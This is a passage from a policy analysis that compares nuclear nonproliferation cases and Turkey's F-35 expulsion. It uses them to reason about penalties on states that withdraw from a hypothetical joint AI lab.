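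Another reviewer, Andrew Coe, disputes Miller's view that rewards work less well than sanctions. Coe thinks American rewards failed with France and Pakistan because both expected to get them whether or not they gave up their nuclear programmes. A joint lab could make the same mistake by letting former members keep most of the benefits. In *The Right Tool*, Petrovics (2021) warns that efforts to stop a nuclear programme can also have unintended and dangerous results, which a study of successes would miss.

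The selection effect Miller describes would also apply to a joint lab. If the penalty worked, the states that depended most on the others for chips would stay, and nobody would count that as a success. The states that left would be those with their own suppliers or a very strong reason to go, so the penalty would seem to fail against each of them. For the same reason, the controls on China are a poor guide to how a more dependent state, such as Canada, would respond to the same threat.

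However, the American threat put trade, aid and sometimes military protection at risk, so the loss L in the stay-or-leave condition was much larger than the loss of chips would be for most states. The threat also penalized something most governments already thought was wrong, and a member that left a lab because of its cost would not attract the same disapproval.

The threat also has to stop when a state complies, because it gives the state no reason to comply if the state expects to suffer either way. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (CNAS, 2019), Miller argues that the United States has repeatedly punished countries after they limited their nuclear programmes. Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew its government.

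### South Korea and Taiwan stay

South Korea and Taiwan are among the few states that gave up nuclear weapons programmes under American pressure. Neither left a shared project, but both risked losing the American reactors, fuel and loans that their civilian nuclear programmes relied on.

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States announced that it would withdraw about 20,000 troops from the country. He arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials pressed France and South Korea to cancel the deal. They held up a loan for a power reactor and warned South Korea that the whole relationship was at stake, including military protection. South Korea dropped the purchase in January 1976.

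South Korea lost a route to nuclear weapons but kept its civilian programme. By staying in its partnership with the United States, it was able to use American technology and fuel to build its own reactor industry, and in 2009 it won a contract to build four reactors in the United Arab Emirates. A joint lab could also help its members build domestic industry by sharing chip orders and training engineers, though this would make it easier for them to leave later.

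Taiwan began its nuclear weapons programme after China tested a bomb in 1964. It bought a research reactor from Canada well suited to making plutonium. The United States supplied the fuel for Taiwan's power stations, and in 1976 and 1977 it used that supply as leverage to make Taiwan shut down its work on extracting plutonium. Taiwan secretly resumed the work in the 1980s. A senior Taiwanese scientist who was working for the CIA fled to the United States in January 1988, and the Americans then had the reactor closed for good.

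Miller thinks sanctions worked in these two cases because both programmes began before the American laws of the 1970s. The two governments had not expected to be punished, so the threat gave them new information. Macdonald doubts that this fully explains Taiwan's case. Its leaders may have believed the threats but hoped to hide the programme, or feared that the United States would abandon them whatever they did. Jacob (2023), who compared Taiwan with Iraq, Libya and Iran, also finds that sanctions sometimes helped end programmes by limiting their resources or changing the government's motives.

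*In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (2017) stresses that both had started these programmes while under American protection. Their dependence may have been why they wanted an alternative, because a government that relies on a single protector has to plan for the protector leaving. Once the United States found out, that same dependence meant they had too much to lose by continuing. Members of a joint lab might therefore start secret programmes of their own as well as withdraw openly, and the lab would need some way to detect the secret programmes.

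### North Korea leaves

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. The treaty offered it civilian nuclear cooperation in return for inspections and a promise not to build weapons. In 1994, after threatening to withdraw, North Korea froze its plutonium production. In return, the United States and its partners promised it two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year.

This arrangement lasted eight years. The Americans were slow to deliver the promised benefits, and North Korea secretly began to enrich uranium, which Miller says broke the spirit of the deal. American officials confronted North Korea about the enrichment in October 2002, and the oil shipments then stopped. On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced it was leaving the treaty.

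The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, but North Korea said one day was enough because it had already given notice in March 1993 and suspended it a day before it would have taken effect. Other governments disagreed about whether this was lawful, and the treaty's members have never formally settled whether North Korea has left. A joint lab could prevent the same argument by requiring a member that cancels its notice to start the full period again if it later decides to leave.

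North Korea lost the oil and the two unfinished reactors, but the Security Council did not punish it for withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Council imposed its first nuclear sanctions in October 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb, which was too late to affect the decision to withdraw. North Korea needed less than four years to get from announcing its withdrawal to testing a bomb, mainly because it already had a working reactor and about 8,000 used fuel rods from which to extract plutonium. Later sanctions cut off most of its legal trade and have made the country much poorer, but it has kept its weapons and has not rejoined the treaty.

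North Korea fits Miller's description of the states that sanctions fail to stop. It had little trade with the United States, and China supplied most of its fuel and food. Its government also cared more about its own survival than about its people's income. Few likely members of a joint lab resemble it, so its defiance is weak evidence about how the Netherlands or Canada would behave. The case better supports having members agree on the penalty before anyone leaves.

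### How the cases compare

The table sets out what each state had when its partners cut it off or threatened to.

| Case | How it happened | Dependence | Home market | Know-how | Other suppliers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, F-35 | Expulsion | High for stealth aircraft | Medium | Fuselage and engine parts | F-16 and Eurofighter, after long delays | Own fighter still needs American engines; talks on return |
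| Britain, Galileo | Voluntary exit from the EU | Low | Small | Satellite payloads and encryption | GPS | Dropped its own system; has not returned |
| Britain, atomic bomb | Cut-off by an ally | High for information | Government only | Bomb design | None | Own bomb in six years; cooperation in twelve |
| South Korea | Threat | High | Government only | Limited | France, until it gave way | Gave up its programme |
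| Taiwan | Threat | High | Government only | Reactor operation | Few | Gave up twice |
| North Korea | Voluntary exit | Low on the United States | Government only | Working reactor | China for fuel and food | Bomb in under four years; has not returned |

A threat to cut a state off seems to work best when it covers much of what the state relies on. South Korea and Taiwan gave way when they risked losing their protector. Turkey needed the F-35, but it kept its place in NATO and could still buy other fighters, and it held on to its Russian missiles for seven years. For most states, losing only AI chips would be closer to Turkey's penalty, unless their economies came to depend on AI much more than they do now.

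Know-how shortened the work but did not remove the need for factories and materials. Britain knew how to design a bomb in 1946 but had to wait for plutonium. Turkish companies still needed an engine for a stealth fighter, although they knew how to build other parts. In both cases the slowest step was one that the state had not done for the shared project. Members of a joint lab could therefore limit what a leaver could do alone by dividing the work so that no member did every step, but this would also make the lab more vulnerable to a member's departure.

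What other suppliers could offer affected whether states built their own replacements. GPS was so good and so cheap that Britain lost its reason to build one. F-16s and Eurofighters were slower to arrive and less advanced than the F-35, and Turkey continued developing KAAN. If a state that left the lab could buy Chinese chips that were good enough, it might follow Britain and not build its own industry. The members would then have pushed it towards an existing rival supplier without creating a new rival.

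The importance of the home market is harder to judge. It hardly matters for nuclear weapons, because a government will pay almost any price for a small number. It matters for aircraft, which is one reason Turkey has tried to sell its KAAN fighter abroad. In July 2025 Turkey signed a contract to supply 48 to Indonesia, but each would need two engines that the United States could refuse to license. Chips need even larger sales to cover their fixed costs, so KAAN is a better guide than the British bomb to how much the home market matters for chips.

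Six cases cannot separate these influences, because four factors, each either high or low, make 16 possible combinations. Britain appears twice, and four of the six cases are about nuclear weapons, for which governments accept losses they would not accept for almost anything else. Historians also remember these cases because something dramatic happened, so any such list is likely to miss states that stayed in a shared project because they would have lost too much by leaving.

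Only two of the six cases were voluntary exits, and neither closely resembles leaving a joint AI lab. North Korea left a treaty it was already breaking. Britain left the EU for reasons unrelated to satellites, and ministers spent months trying to stay in Galileo. No state in these cases left a shared technology project to pursue the same technology alone, which is the departure a lab's members would fear most.
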